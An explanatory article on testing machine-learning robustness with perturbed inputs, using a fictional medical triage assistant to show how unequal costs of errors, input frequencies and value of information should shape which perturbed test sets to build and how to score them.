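# When robustness to changed inputs matters: unequal costs of error and the choice of perturbed test sets

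## Loss, risk and perturbed test sets

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving good outputs when its inputs change. Testers measure it by altering inputs whose correct outputs they know and running the model again. The alteration may be a typing error, a different wording, blur on a photograph, or a change that an attacker picked because it makes the model fail. Some errors matter much more than others, depending on what people do with the output.

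An assistant built on a language model might read a patient's message and advise urgent care, a routine appointment or self-care at home. If a patient writes "I have had a crushing pain in the middle of my chest for an hour, and it is spreading into my left arm", the right advice is urgent care. The same patient typing in a hurry might send "crushng pain in midle of chest 1 hr, spreding to left arm". Someone less used to describing symptoms might write "my chest feels really heavy and my arm's gone funny".

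Messages like the last two are ordinary. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) notes that patients often write before any professional has assessed them, and that their messages may be incomplete, informal or clinically ambiguous. Triage is the task of deciding what level of care a patient needs and how soon. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots for patients, points out that bad advice leads some people to wait when they should not and others to seek care they do not need.

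### Loss and cost

A loss function is a rule that assigns a number to each output on each input, higher when the output is worse. Expected loss is the average of that number over a stated distribution of inputs. For a model $f$, an input $x$ with correct output $y$, a loss function $L$ and a distribution $D$,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),\,y)\big].$$

Statisticians call expected loss risk, as does the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The simplest loss function assigns 1 to any wrong output and 0 to a right one. Expected loss is then the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, and accuracy is one minus that share. Anyone who reports accuracy has therefore already chosen a loss function, one that treats telling a heart-attack patient to rest at home as equal to booking a healthy person an appointment.

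The cost of an error is the harm done when someone acts on a particular wrong output. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage benchmark for Nigerian primary care, assigns costs for an assumed scenario: 20 for treating a patient on the spot who needs immediate referral, 8 for referring that patient for later the same day, and 1 for making a same-day referral for someone the clinic could have treated itself. If two versions of the chest-pain assistant each made five errors in 100 messages, both would be 95% accurate. Under these costs, a version that booked five needless appointments would have an average loss of 0.05, while one that told five patients with emergencies to stay at home would have an average loss of 1.0. *IyawoBench v2.0* treats a model with an average loss below 1.5 as fit to deploy, so even the second version would pass.

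An average also depends on the mix of inputs in the test set, which seldom matches the deployment distribution, or how often each kind of input occurs when the system is in use. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,954 clinical cases to test triage advice; 1,511 came from a dermatology collection and 195 from a Reddit forum where patients ask clinicians questions. No clinic receives that mix of cases, and an accuracy figure pooled over the whole collection would mostly measure performance on skin complaints. In some applications, nobody knows the deployment distribution. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, consider this a safety problem in itself, because a model trained on one distribution can do much harm on another.

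Rare inputs seldom have much effect on the average loss. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives an example in which a predictor could be wrong over a range of very unlikely inputs and still have nearly the lowest possible risk. This conclusion is easy to accept because the example assigns the same loss to errors on all inputs.

The loss used to train the model is usually different again. Most classifiers and language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output (for a language model, the word that came next). Suppose the assistant gives urgent care a probability of 0.6 on the chest-pain message. The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.6$, about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 lies on a routine appointment or on self-care, even though the likely mistake has a loss of 8 in the first case and 20 in the second.

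Varshney and Alemzadeh criticized standard loss functions in 2016 for measuring an abstract distance between prediction and truth, without reference to loss of life or of quality of life. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) treats this mismatch between loss and real consequences as an established finding that predates language models, and cites work by Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022) in which reducing prediction error did not necessarily improve decisions based on the predictions. Developers can narrow the gap by including the costs of errors in training. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) builds clinical misclassification costs into cross-entropy, and *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) multiplies each training example's loss by the cost of getting that example wrong. Both methods need someone to supply the costs. A tester can also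 score a finished model with a different loss function from the one used to train it, and for triage the natural choice is the cost of the error.

### Three scores on a perturbed test set

A perturbation is a specified change to an input, such as a typo, a rewording or added noise. Testers build a perturbed test set by applying perturbations to inputs whose correct outputs are known. Gourabathina and colleagues turned 1,954 cases into 6,232 scenarios. For some versions, they had a language model rewrite the case in an emotional, colloquial tone or a hesitant, anxious one. For others, they swapped or removed the patient's gender. Three physicians judged the unaltered version of each case used in the comparison with doctors, and their majority answer served as the correct one for every rewrite of that case. This works only if the rewrite doesn't change the correct answer, which a tester has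 to check.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much checking it can take to confirm that reworded questions keep their meaning. The researchers used one model to reword factual and mathematical questions, and discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then filtered the rest for meaning, using one model as a judge and a second to test whether the original and the reworded version logically implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that the two questions asked exactly the same thing.

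Once the set exists, there is more than one way to score a model on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote down three measures side by side for image classifiers. Let $T$ be the set of allowed perturbations, $t(x)$ the input after perturbation $t$, and $P$ a distribution that gives the chance of drawing each $t$. In terms of loss, and with the worst case taken separately for each input, the scores are:

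$$\text{average loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}\big[L(f(t(x)),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t\in T} L(f(t(x)),\,y)\Big]$$

$$\text{rate of changed answers} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x))\neq f(x)\}\big]$$

Average loss is taken over perturbations drawn at random, ideally as often as they occur in real life. Worst-case loss uses only the most damaging perturbation in the set for each input, however likely the others are. The rate of changed answers measures how often the model's answer on the altered input differs from its answer on the original. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two answers differ, and the correct output $y$ is not used.

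Five rewordings of the chest-pain message are enough to show how these scores can differ. Suppose a doctor would send every version to urgent care and, as above, the loss is 8 for advising a routine appointment and 20 for advising self-care. Three imaginary assistants answer as follows.

| Wording | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | urgent | self-care | urgent |
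| Misspelled | urgent | self-care | urgent |
| Everyday words | urgent | self-care | routine |
| Vague | self-care | self-care | routine |
| Apologetic ("sorry if this is nothing") | urgent | self-care | routine |
| Arm mentioned before chest | urgent | self-care | urgent |
| Average loss over the five rewordings | 4 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Worst-case loss | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Rate of changed answers | 20% | 0% | 60% |

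Each assistant does best on one measure. A has the lowest average loss, and C has the lowest worst-case loss because it never tells the patient to stay at home. B is perfectly stable but gives dangerous advice every time. This is possible because, as Racharak et al. (2025) describe in *Test It Before You Trust It*, an invariance test checks whether the output stays the same when the input changes, not whether either output is correct. The comparison of worst-case losses also depends on the loss function, because if every error had a loss of 1, all three assistants would have a worst-case loss of 1.

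The same disagreement occurs with real models. Faghih and colleagues report the accuracy versions of these scores: accuracy averaged over all wordings of a question, the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, and the share on which different wordings lead to different grades. Across 13 models and four question sets, rewording typically changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but up to 47% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting results. On one factual test, they scored the small model Qwen-3 1.7B on both its original answer to each question and its majority answer over the rewordings. The two answers got different grades on 23% of the questions, but accuracy was identical because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and within the Qwen 3 family the larger ones were steadier, so these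 figures may well be lower for current systems, although gains and losses can cancel in any average.

Tests on medical tasks give similar results. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that a chest X-ray model answered 78.7% of questions correctly but changed 74% of its predictions under rewording. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of perturbation, but one lost six points of accuracy and the other eight, because some of the changes were from one wrong label to another. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy on clinical records could have very different flip rates.

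Published flip rates use different definitions. *PSF-Med* (2026), another test on medical images, counts a question as flipped if any rewording changes the answer. By that definition, Assistants A and C are equally unstable. Adding rewordings can raise this rate and the worst-case loss but never lower them, so results from a set of five and a set of fifty are not comparable. The choice of definition may matter less within a single test set. On 500 questions, *PSF-Med* compared its rate with one based on disagreement between all pairs of wordings, and both ranked the models in the same order.

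### Where the practice came from

Perturbation testing in its current form began in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network mislabel it. For every network and image they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see. On handwritten digits, the altered images reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left the network right about half the time. Searching for the worst case had exposed failures that random sampling would almost never find. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, argued that good expected performance can mislead, and proposed a contest in which a model would lose if it made a single confident error on an unmistakable picture of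 a bird or a bicycle.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a benchmark of image corruptions that can occur without an attacker. They applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to a standard set of photographs, each at five strengths, producing 75 versions of the set. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for generating behavioural tests of language models, including rewordings that should not change the output. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment-detection product found new bugs with the tool, even though it had already tested the product extensively.

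Since then, tests have stopped being scarce. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied seven families of perturbation, at five levels each, to 100 school mathematics problems and obtained 4,473 tests that passed the validity checks. A patient's message can be perturbed in at least as many ways. A tester can vary its spelling, tone, length, dialect or order of symptoms, alone or in combination, whether the message is about chest pain, rashes or repeat prescriptions. Each choice yields another perturbed test set, with three more scores that may not agree, so the tester has to decide which sets are worth building.

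## When a perturbed test set is worth studying

One way to choose among perturbed test sets is to ask what the errors in each would cost once people use the system. This approach treats the total expected cost of a model's errors as a sum over regions, where a region is a set of inputs grouped for testing, such as informal messages about chest pain. Each region contributes its frequency multiplied by the model's error rate there and by the cost of an error. The approach also assumes that a test is worth running only if its result could change a decision, such as whether to retrain the model, release it or add a safeguard. So if no plausible error rate in a region would change any decision, a test set for that region is not worth studying.

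### Frequency, error rate and cost

Let $f_i$ be the share of inputs that fall in region $i$, $e_i$ the share of those that the model gets wrong, and $c_i$ the average cost of one such error. The expected cost per input is

$$C = \sum_i f_i \, e_i \, c_i .$$

This is the expected loss from the previous section, with the cost of errors as the loss function and the inputs sorted into regions.

Without the costs, the formula is familiar from software reliability. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, used it to estimate the chance that a classifier will get its next input wrong. They divided the possible inputs into small regions, each with a single correct label, and estimated how often users would send an input from each region and how often the model would mislabel one. They multiplied the two estimates for each region and added up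 the results. Their example needed 62,500 regions even though each input was only two numbers, so a tester working with patients' messages has to draw much broader regions by judgment. They noted that if the inputs were traffic lights, mistaking red for green would be critical to safety and other mistakes would only affect performance, but for brevity they counted both kinds alike.

Many perturbed inputs are so rare in use that they may not be worth testing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers are likely to waste their budget on perturbed inputs that users will hardly ever send. They cite a study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*,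 compared testing methods by how often a program would fail in use after developers had fixed every failure the tests found. In their mathematical models, the method that found the most failures sometimes produced the less reliable program, because the failures it found were trivial ones that users would seldom meet.

Frankl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they judged a bug's importance only by its effect on reliability, although the consequences of failure can vary greatly between bugs. This is a serious omission for a medical assistant. A bug that would cause a failure once in 5,000 years for a single user would cause about 200 failures a year among a million users. If each failure sent a heart-attack patient back to bed, that bug could easily be the most important one in the system.

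### Three regions compared

In this fictional example, the developers of a triage assistant are considering three perturbed test sets. The first contains low-risk questions with typos. These make up 30% of messages, and the typos raise the model's error rate from 2% to 6%. An error has a cost of 1, roughly the trouble of a needless appointment. The second contains informal descriptions of chest pain. These make up 0.5% of messages, and the informal wording raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. An error has a cost of 1,000 because someone having a heart attack may stay at home. The third contains strings of random characters, which make up 0.001% of messages. The model responds wrongly to 60% of them, again at a cost of 1 per error. A random string has no properly written original for comparison, so the table counts all the errors on these strings.

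| Region | Share of messages | Error rate | Cost per error | Added errors per million messages | Added cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in low-risk questions | 30% | 2% → 6% | 1 | 12,000 | 0.012 |
| Informal descriptions of chest pain | 0.5% | 2% → 4% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Random characters | 0.001% | 60% | 1 | 6 | 0.000006 |

A pooled error rate counts every error equally, so a team that set out to lower it would fix the typos first, because they add 12,000 errors and informal descriptions of chest pain add only 100. This would remove errors with a total cost of 12,000 and leave the chest pain errors, which have a total cost of 100,000.

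Ranking the regions by error rate alone would be even worse, because random characters would come first. Even if the model failed on every random string, the cost would be only 0.00001 per message. A tester can calculate this maximum cost before running anything by multiplying the region's frequency by the cost of an error. The maximum is 0.3 for typos and 5 for chest pain. A negligible maximum is a good reason to skip a region, unless failures there are evidence about more costly failures elsewhere.

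Real models with similar error rates can also differ in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the answers of 21 open-weight models (those with published parameters) to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4, then used a measure from seismology to estimate how quickly each model's errors become rarer as they become more severe. In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the two error rates were within five percentage points of each other but the severity profiles were clearly different.

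*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own cost of error and tested 20 models. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards right answers and declining questions that have no proper answer, and deducts the cost of each wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right and Gemini 3.6 Flash got 62%, but Gemini had the higher score, 0.82 against 0.73. Sol did better in subjects where errors had a low cost and lost more where the cost was high. Costs explain only part of the gap, because half of the questions had no proper answer, and Gemini declined 92% of these while Sol declined 62%.

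### Cheap errors and hidden costs

Low loss on a perturbed test set can be poor evidence of safety. If every error on these inputs would be minor, even high loss would do little harm, and no further testing is needed. If errors would be serious on a few inputs and minor on the rest, a low average loss can hide failures on those few, so they need to be tested separately.

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 misspelled messages. Of these, 990 ask about opening hours or repeat prescriptions, and ten ask what to do after taking too much of a medicine. The model gets 25 of the 990 wrong and five of the ten. Its overall error rate of 3% looks low, but if an error costs 1 on an ordinary question and 1,000 on an overdose question, the five overdose errors account for 5,000 of the total cost of 5,025. Scoring by cost reveals this problem only because the test set includes the ten overdose messages. A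 tester who had collected only the other 990 would have seen an error rate of 2.5% and might have concluded that errors on misspelled messages do little harm.

Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a related problem with medical devices that use AI. They cite an analysis of 130 devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, 93 of which had not been assessed at more than one site. Of those 93, 54 were high-risk. Good results at one hospital may be weak evidence of how well a device works for a group of patients whom that hospital rarely sees. A tester therefore needs to know what kinds of message and patient a region contains before deciding that errors there do little harm.

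### What a test result could change

The ceiling shows how much a region could matter, but whether the region deserves a test also depends on what the developers already know and what they could do with the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it. For instance, the developers should know whether the result alone will decide a release or experts will analyze it further.

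Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, likewise want each evaluation to have a clear role in decision-making. The paper came out of a roundtable of data scientists from universities and technology companies, and its authors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft staff. They don't expect every test to decide a release. For example, a test of one debugging task can help developers improve a coding agent even if the weakness it reveals is no reason to delay the launch. They write that whether a weakness should delay a launch depends on how often users encounter it and how serious its consequences are. These are two of the three factors in the formula above.

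Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a diagnostic test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities for a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the higher one, and test only between them. Outside that range, the test's risks and limited reliability outweigh the chance that it will improve the treatment.

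Decision theorists call the expected benefit of seeing a result before choosing the value of information. Let $a$ be one of the available options, $e$ the unknown error rate, and $C(a,e)$ the cost of choosing $a$ when the error rate is $e$. For a test that reveals $e$ exactly, the value is

$$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[C(a,e)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\min_a C(a,e)\big].$$

The first term is the expected cost if the developers choose the best option without running the test. The second is the expected cost if they run the test first and then choose the best option for the error rate they find. $V$ is zero if the same option is best at every error rate they think possible.

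To continue the fictional example, suppose misspelled questions about the side effects of medicines make up 2% of messages and each error costs 100. Nobody has tested the model on these questions, and the developers think its error rate on them is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. They can let the model answer, or pass all such messages to a nurse, who we assume makes no mistakes, at a cost of 5 each.

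Letting the model answer would cost 1 per message at the lower error rate and 15 at the higher one, or 8 on average. Without a test, the developers should therefore choose the nurse, at a cost of 5. With a test, they would let the model answer if its error rate was 1% and call in the nurse if it was 15%, for an expected cost of 3, the average of 1 and 5. The test thus saves 2 for each message in the region, or 40,000 per million messages of all kinds. Real tests are less exact, but even a hundred messages would nearly always be enough to distinguish the two rates, since the model would make about one error at 1% and about 15 at 15%.

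Now suppose the developers have retrained the model on informal descriptions of chest pain, and several large tests have put its error rate there between 0.1% and 0.3%. At 1,000 per error, letting the model answer costs between 1 and 3 per message, compared with 5 for the nurse. The model should answer at every error rate in that range, so another test has no value. The next test should therefore be on side effects, even though the ceiling is only 2 there and 5 for chest pain. The chest-pain test would become valuable again if the developers changed the model in a way that might undo the improvement.

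The cost of testing also counts. Gupta and colleagues describe the utility of an evaluation as its expected information gain minus its expected ethical harm and expected cost, and stress that a team has to forecast all three. For a perturbed test set, much of the cost is likely to be the time physicians spend deciding the correct answers. Suppose this comes to 4,000 for the questions about side effects, and the developers expect to use the result for a million messages. Let $p$ be their probability that the error rate is 15%. Without the test, they would let the model answer if $p$ is below 2/7 and choose the nurse if it is higher. The test is worth $200{,}000p$ in the first case and $80{,}000(1-p)$ in the second, so it is worth its cost when $p$ lies between 2% and 95%. These limits correspond to the two thresholds a doctor uses when deciding whether to test for a disease, with a high error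 rate in place of the disease.

Changing a decision is useful only if it leads to a better outcome. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, from the National Academies Press, argues that doctors should not do a test if the patient will not benefit, even if the result changes how they manage the case. In the example, if the nurse misjudged misspelled messages as often as the model did, testing the model on such messages might change who answers them without preventing any harm.

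Some results are also predictable enough that running the test adds little. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from a few of its own scores and the scores of older models. For eight models from early 2025, the median prediction error was between 6 and 12.4 points with one known score, and between 0.5 and 3.7 points with ten. Predictions that close may be good enough for a region where errors do little harm. They would be less helpful for informal descriptions of chest pain, where the error rate rose by only two points.

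### When the frequencies are wrong

All three factors in the formula are estimates. Frequencies are probably the easiest to measure once a system is in use, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the way people use a system may change after release, which would change the frequencies too. Training data often can't be used to estimate them, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of each kind of input so that the model learns to handle all of them.

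Keeping the regions separate makes these changes easier to handle. If a hospital started recommending the assistant to heart patients and informal messages about chest pain rose from 0.5% to 2% of the total, the added cost from those messages would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, averaged over all messages. The developers could calculate this from the old error rates without a new test, as long as the new patients wrote much as the old ones did.

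Chou and colleagues explain that this kind of reweighting can correct for a change in how common each task is, but can't supply results for a task that was absent from the trial, no matter how much data the trial produced. For example, a two-week trial of a coding agent might cover only routine debugging, and people might start using the agent to migrate code after release. Similarly, if patients begin pasting laboratory reports into the triage assistant, the developers need a new region and a new test set.

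A tester who misjudges how often inputs occur may also skip a region that matters. For models that screen ideas before live experiments, Chou and colleagues recommend auditing a random subset of the rejected ideas. A tester could do the same with skipped regions, running a small test on a few of them each time and looking at what users sent. Attackers need different treatment because they choose inputs that cause errors, so an input's past frequency is a poor guide to how often they will send it.

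### When people disagree about costs

Costs are harder to establish than frequencies. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (2023) recommends choosing a predictive model by its expected value instead of its accuracy. It says that the hardest part is perhaps the trade-offs between competing outcomes, because someone has to put them on a common scale. In the triage example, someone has to decide how many needless appointments are as bad as one missed heart attack.

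An approximate answer is often enough. Informal descriptions of chest pain add 0.0001 errors per message, so their added cost is 0.0001 times the cost of an error. The table varies the cost of an error and leaves everything else unchanged, including the 0.012 added by typos.

| Assumed cost of a chest-pain error | Added cost per message | Region with the higher added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | Typos |
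| 50 | 0.005 | Typos |
| 120 | 0.012 | Equal |
| 300 | 0.03 | Chest pain |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | Chest pain |

The ranking changes at a cost of 120, so two doctors who put the cost at 200 and 1,000 should still agree to test chest pain first. If one of them said 50, they would have to resolve the disagreement or build both test sets. Mistakes in separate estimates can also combine. At a cost of 300, chest pain still ranks first, but if such messages were also a third as common as the developers thought, its added cost would fall to 0.01 and typos would move ahead. Random characters rank last in all these cases. At a 60% error rate, they would have to be 2,000 times as common or as costly to match typos.

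Lei and colleagues ran a similar check on one of their assumptions, the penalty for declining a question that the model could have answered. They had set it at 2 points, and a right answer earns 1 point. The ranking of the 20 models hardly changed for penalties between 0.5 and 4, began to shift more clearly at 8, and differed substantially at 16 and above. Someone who finds 2 a little too strict or too lenient can therefore still use the ranking. A clinic with no staff to take over declined questions may need a much higher penalty, and would have to calculate its own ranking.

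The costs that Lei and colleagues assign to wrong answers show how difficult it is to put numbers on harm. They had language models pick, from four questions at a time, the ones where a failure would have the greatest and the least consequences, then combined these choices statistically into a cost for each question. When 25 people judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, the correlation between the human and model rankings was 0.71, so they broadly agreed on which errors were worse, with many exceptions. Even perfect agreement on the ranking would not determine how many times worse one error is than another, and the choice between typos and chest pain depends on whether the ratio of their costs is above or below 120. Lei and colleagues also acknowledge that the costs of errors and the penalty for declining both vary in real applications.

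### When costs do not add up

The formula treats the harm from each error as independent of the others, which is often wrong. Suppose the 12,000 added errors from typos all lead to needless appointments. Clinics might absorb the first 5,000 with a harm of 1 each, after which every further one delays the care of someone who is ill, a harm of 20. The total would then be 145,000 per million messages, more than the 100,000 from chest pain, and the ranking would reverse even though each of these errors does far less harm than a missed heart attack. Harms can also overlap. For example, a patient who gets the same wrong advice in three successive messages may be harmed only once.

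Some people would object to adding such costs, because no number of needless appointments could justify a death. Chou and colleagues allow for a view like this when they say that rare but damaging failures may be enough to block a launch even if average quality improves. Others may care how certain an improvement is. Frankl and colleagues note that a developer might prefer a testing method that almost certainly brings a modest gain in reliability to one that might bring a large gain. An expected cost can't represent either preference. Developers with either view can still use the formula to choose among regions where errors do little harm, and set a separate limit on errors in the dangerous regions.

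None of this justifies using the pooled error rate instead, since that rate, like accuracy, assumes equal costs. The character error rate, used for software that reads text from images, makes the same assumption. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) proposes weighting each wrong character by the damage it does, and notes that giving every error a weight of 1 produces the ordinary character error rate. A developer who reports only the triage assistant's pooled error rate because nobody can agree on the cost of a missed heart attack has in effect set that cost at 1, a tenth of the lowest figure in the table.

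## What closeness to a known input tells us

If a small change to an input can't alter the correct output, a tester can reuse the original input's label (its known correct output) without having an expert review the new input. Gourabathina and colleagues reused their physicians' answers this way.

Suppose a tester has 200 messages about chest pain and wants 20 rewordings of each. If three physicians each spend two minutes labeling every message, the originals take 20 hours in total and the rewordings take another 400. Reusing each original's label for its rewordings saves the 400 hours. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks ?* mainly summarizes a criticism of tiny image changes as a model of real attacks. It also suggests that these changes are popular for a similar reason, since a researcher can define them in one short equation and needs no knowledge of the subject.

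An input close to a known one is easy to score, but it may be unlikely to occur, and an error on it may do little harm. A photograph with one particular pattern of faint noise is very close to its original, but no camera may ever produce it. "My chest feels really heavy and my arm's gone funny" shares few words with a textbook description of a heart attack, yet patients send messages like it. When a changed input has the same meaning as the original, though, the tester can estimate the harm of an error from the original, because bad advice does about as much harm however the patient words the message. A tester who wants to include harmful errors should therefore start from originals on which an error would do serious harm.

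### Distances for images and text

For images, the usual definition of "close" is a norm ball. A computer stores an image $x$ as a list of pixel values, here between 0 and 1, and the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it is

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Each pixel of an image $x$ may change by at most $\varepsilon$. Testers assume that all the resulting images have the same label as $x$, and search them for one that the model gets wrong.

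This distance often disagrees with what people see. If a black-and-white picture of a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the right, some pixels at the edges of the strokes go from black to white. The distance is then 1, the largest possible, although a viewer sees the same digit. A small distance can also accompany a change that is obvious to a viewer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch, next to one with random noise that a viewer would hardly notice. Both are equally far from the original by another common norm, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes.

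Similar measures exist for text, such as edit distance, which counts the characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The table shows how poorly edit distance can reflect changes in the right advice.

| Original | Altered version | Edit distance | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough for three days, no chest pain | cough for three days, chest pain | 3 | Changes |
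| I take 50 mcg of levothyroxine | I take 50 mg of levothyroxine | 1 | Changes |
| what time do you open on saturday | wat tiem do u opn on saterday | 7 | Stays the same |

Doctors prescribe levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in micrograms (mcg). Fifty milligrams would be a thousand times a 50 mcg dose, so the assistant should at least ask the patient to check the packet.

Embedding similarity is meant to approximate similarity in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, and testers treat two texts as close if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. But words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences, which can give them similar embeddings. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) collected synonyms by taking words with similar embeddings. In one of their examples, a synonym swap changed "have continued to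 operate" to the ungrammatical "have incessant to operate".

A better measure would help, but a perfect one is as hard to construct as the original task is to solve. Tramèr and colleagues proved this for distances they call aligned, in which any two inputs with the same correct label are always closer to each other than either is to an input with a different label. A clinic with such a distance wouldn't need a separate triage model, because it could take one correctly labelled message for each kind of advice, find which of these was closest to a new message, and give the same advice without ever being wrong.

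### Too sensitive or too invariant

When an input changes, a model that was right about the original can make two opposite mistakes.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same | Right | Excessive sensitivity |
| Correct answer changes | Excessive invariance | Right, if the new answer is the correct one |

A test set made only of meaning-preserving perturbations can't detect excessive invariance, because none of its inputs calls for a new answer.

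Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how severe this fault could be in image classifiers. They built a network they could run backwards, which let them reconstruct a picture by combining the network's final scores for one image with information from another image that its scores did not depend on. Using a network trained on photographs in 1,000 categories, they could replace the visible content of almost any image without changing the probability assigned to any category.

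In another experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position showed which digit it was. Networks trained on these pictures made no errors on them. When the researchers removed the pixel, a standard network got 74% wrong, because it had learned to rely on the pixel rather than the digit. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does not reward a network for using more clues than it needs. When they added terms to the loss that discouraged ignoring useful information, their reversible network's error rate on pictures without the pixel fell from 57% to 35%.

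Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a model to resist small changes can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr and colleagues then measured the effect. Their program altered 100 images of handwritten digits within a set limit, basing each change on a similar image of a different digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

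The researchers also tested a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the standard test images, it would keep the right label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the people's labels only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the old labels still applied.

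Networks without robustness training had the same fault to a lesser degree. When people saw a new digit in an image altered by up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with them 33% of the time, and one trained to resist changes of that size never did. Tramèr and colleagues think normal accuracy tests don't reveal this because the digits in the dataset are all centred and straightened. A network can rely on clues that hold only in that dataset, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 even after a lot of noise is added. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

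These were small networks on an easy task, but researchers have since found related problems elsewhere. Chen, Ji and Evans trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly replacing words with synonyms. This reduced the success rate of attacks using synonyms from 37% to 11%. However, when an attack replaced a word with its opposite, the model wrongly kept its answer 63% of the time, up from 57%. When they also trained the model to keep opposites apart, the rates were 26% for synonyms and 34% for opposites. Both were better than with ordinary training, so a developer can reduce both faults at once, but the model resisted synonym attacks less well than when trained on synonyms alone. Some of the swaps for opposites may not have changed the correct answer, since a word can be irrelevant to whether one sentence follows from another.

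Even when each pixel can change only slightly, an altered image may no longer fit its original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined attacks on small colour photographs under the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, or about 3% of the full range. They estimated from a small study with human participants that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. Someone who judged every image correctly would score about 90%, and a model could score higher only by agreeing with wrong labels. The best network they trained scored 74%, so wrong labels explain only part of its errors.

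Excessive invariance also occurs in general-purpose language models. Golsefid altered some school mathematics problems so that they had no answer, which the model should point out. Four models recognized 92–95% of the problems with essential information missing. Three of the four flagged only 7–8% of the problems with an impossible premise, and otherwise did the arithmetic and gave a number. The fourth, the small model phi4-mini, flagged 47%. All four models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better.

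### Distance as a change in the best action

Which fault does more harm depends on the message. If a typo makes the triage assistant send someone with a mild cough to urgent care, the patient wastes a trip. If the assistant gives the same advice for "chest pain" as for "no chest pain", someone having a heart attack may stay at home. A useful distance between two messages should therefore depend on how much harm it would do to answer the second with the advice given for the first.

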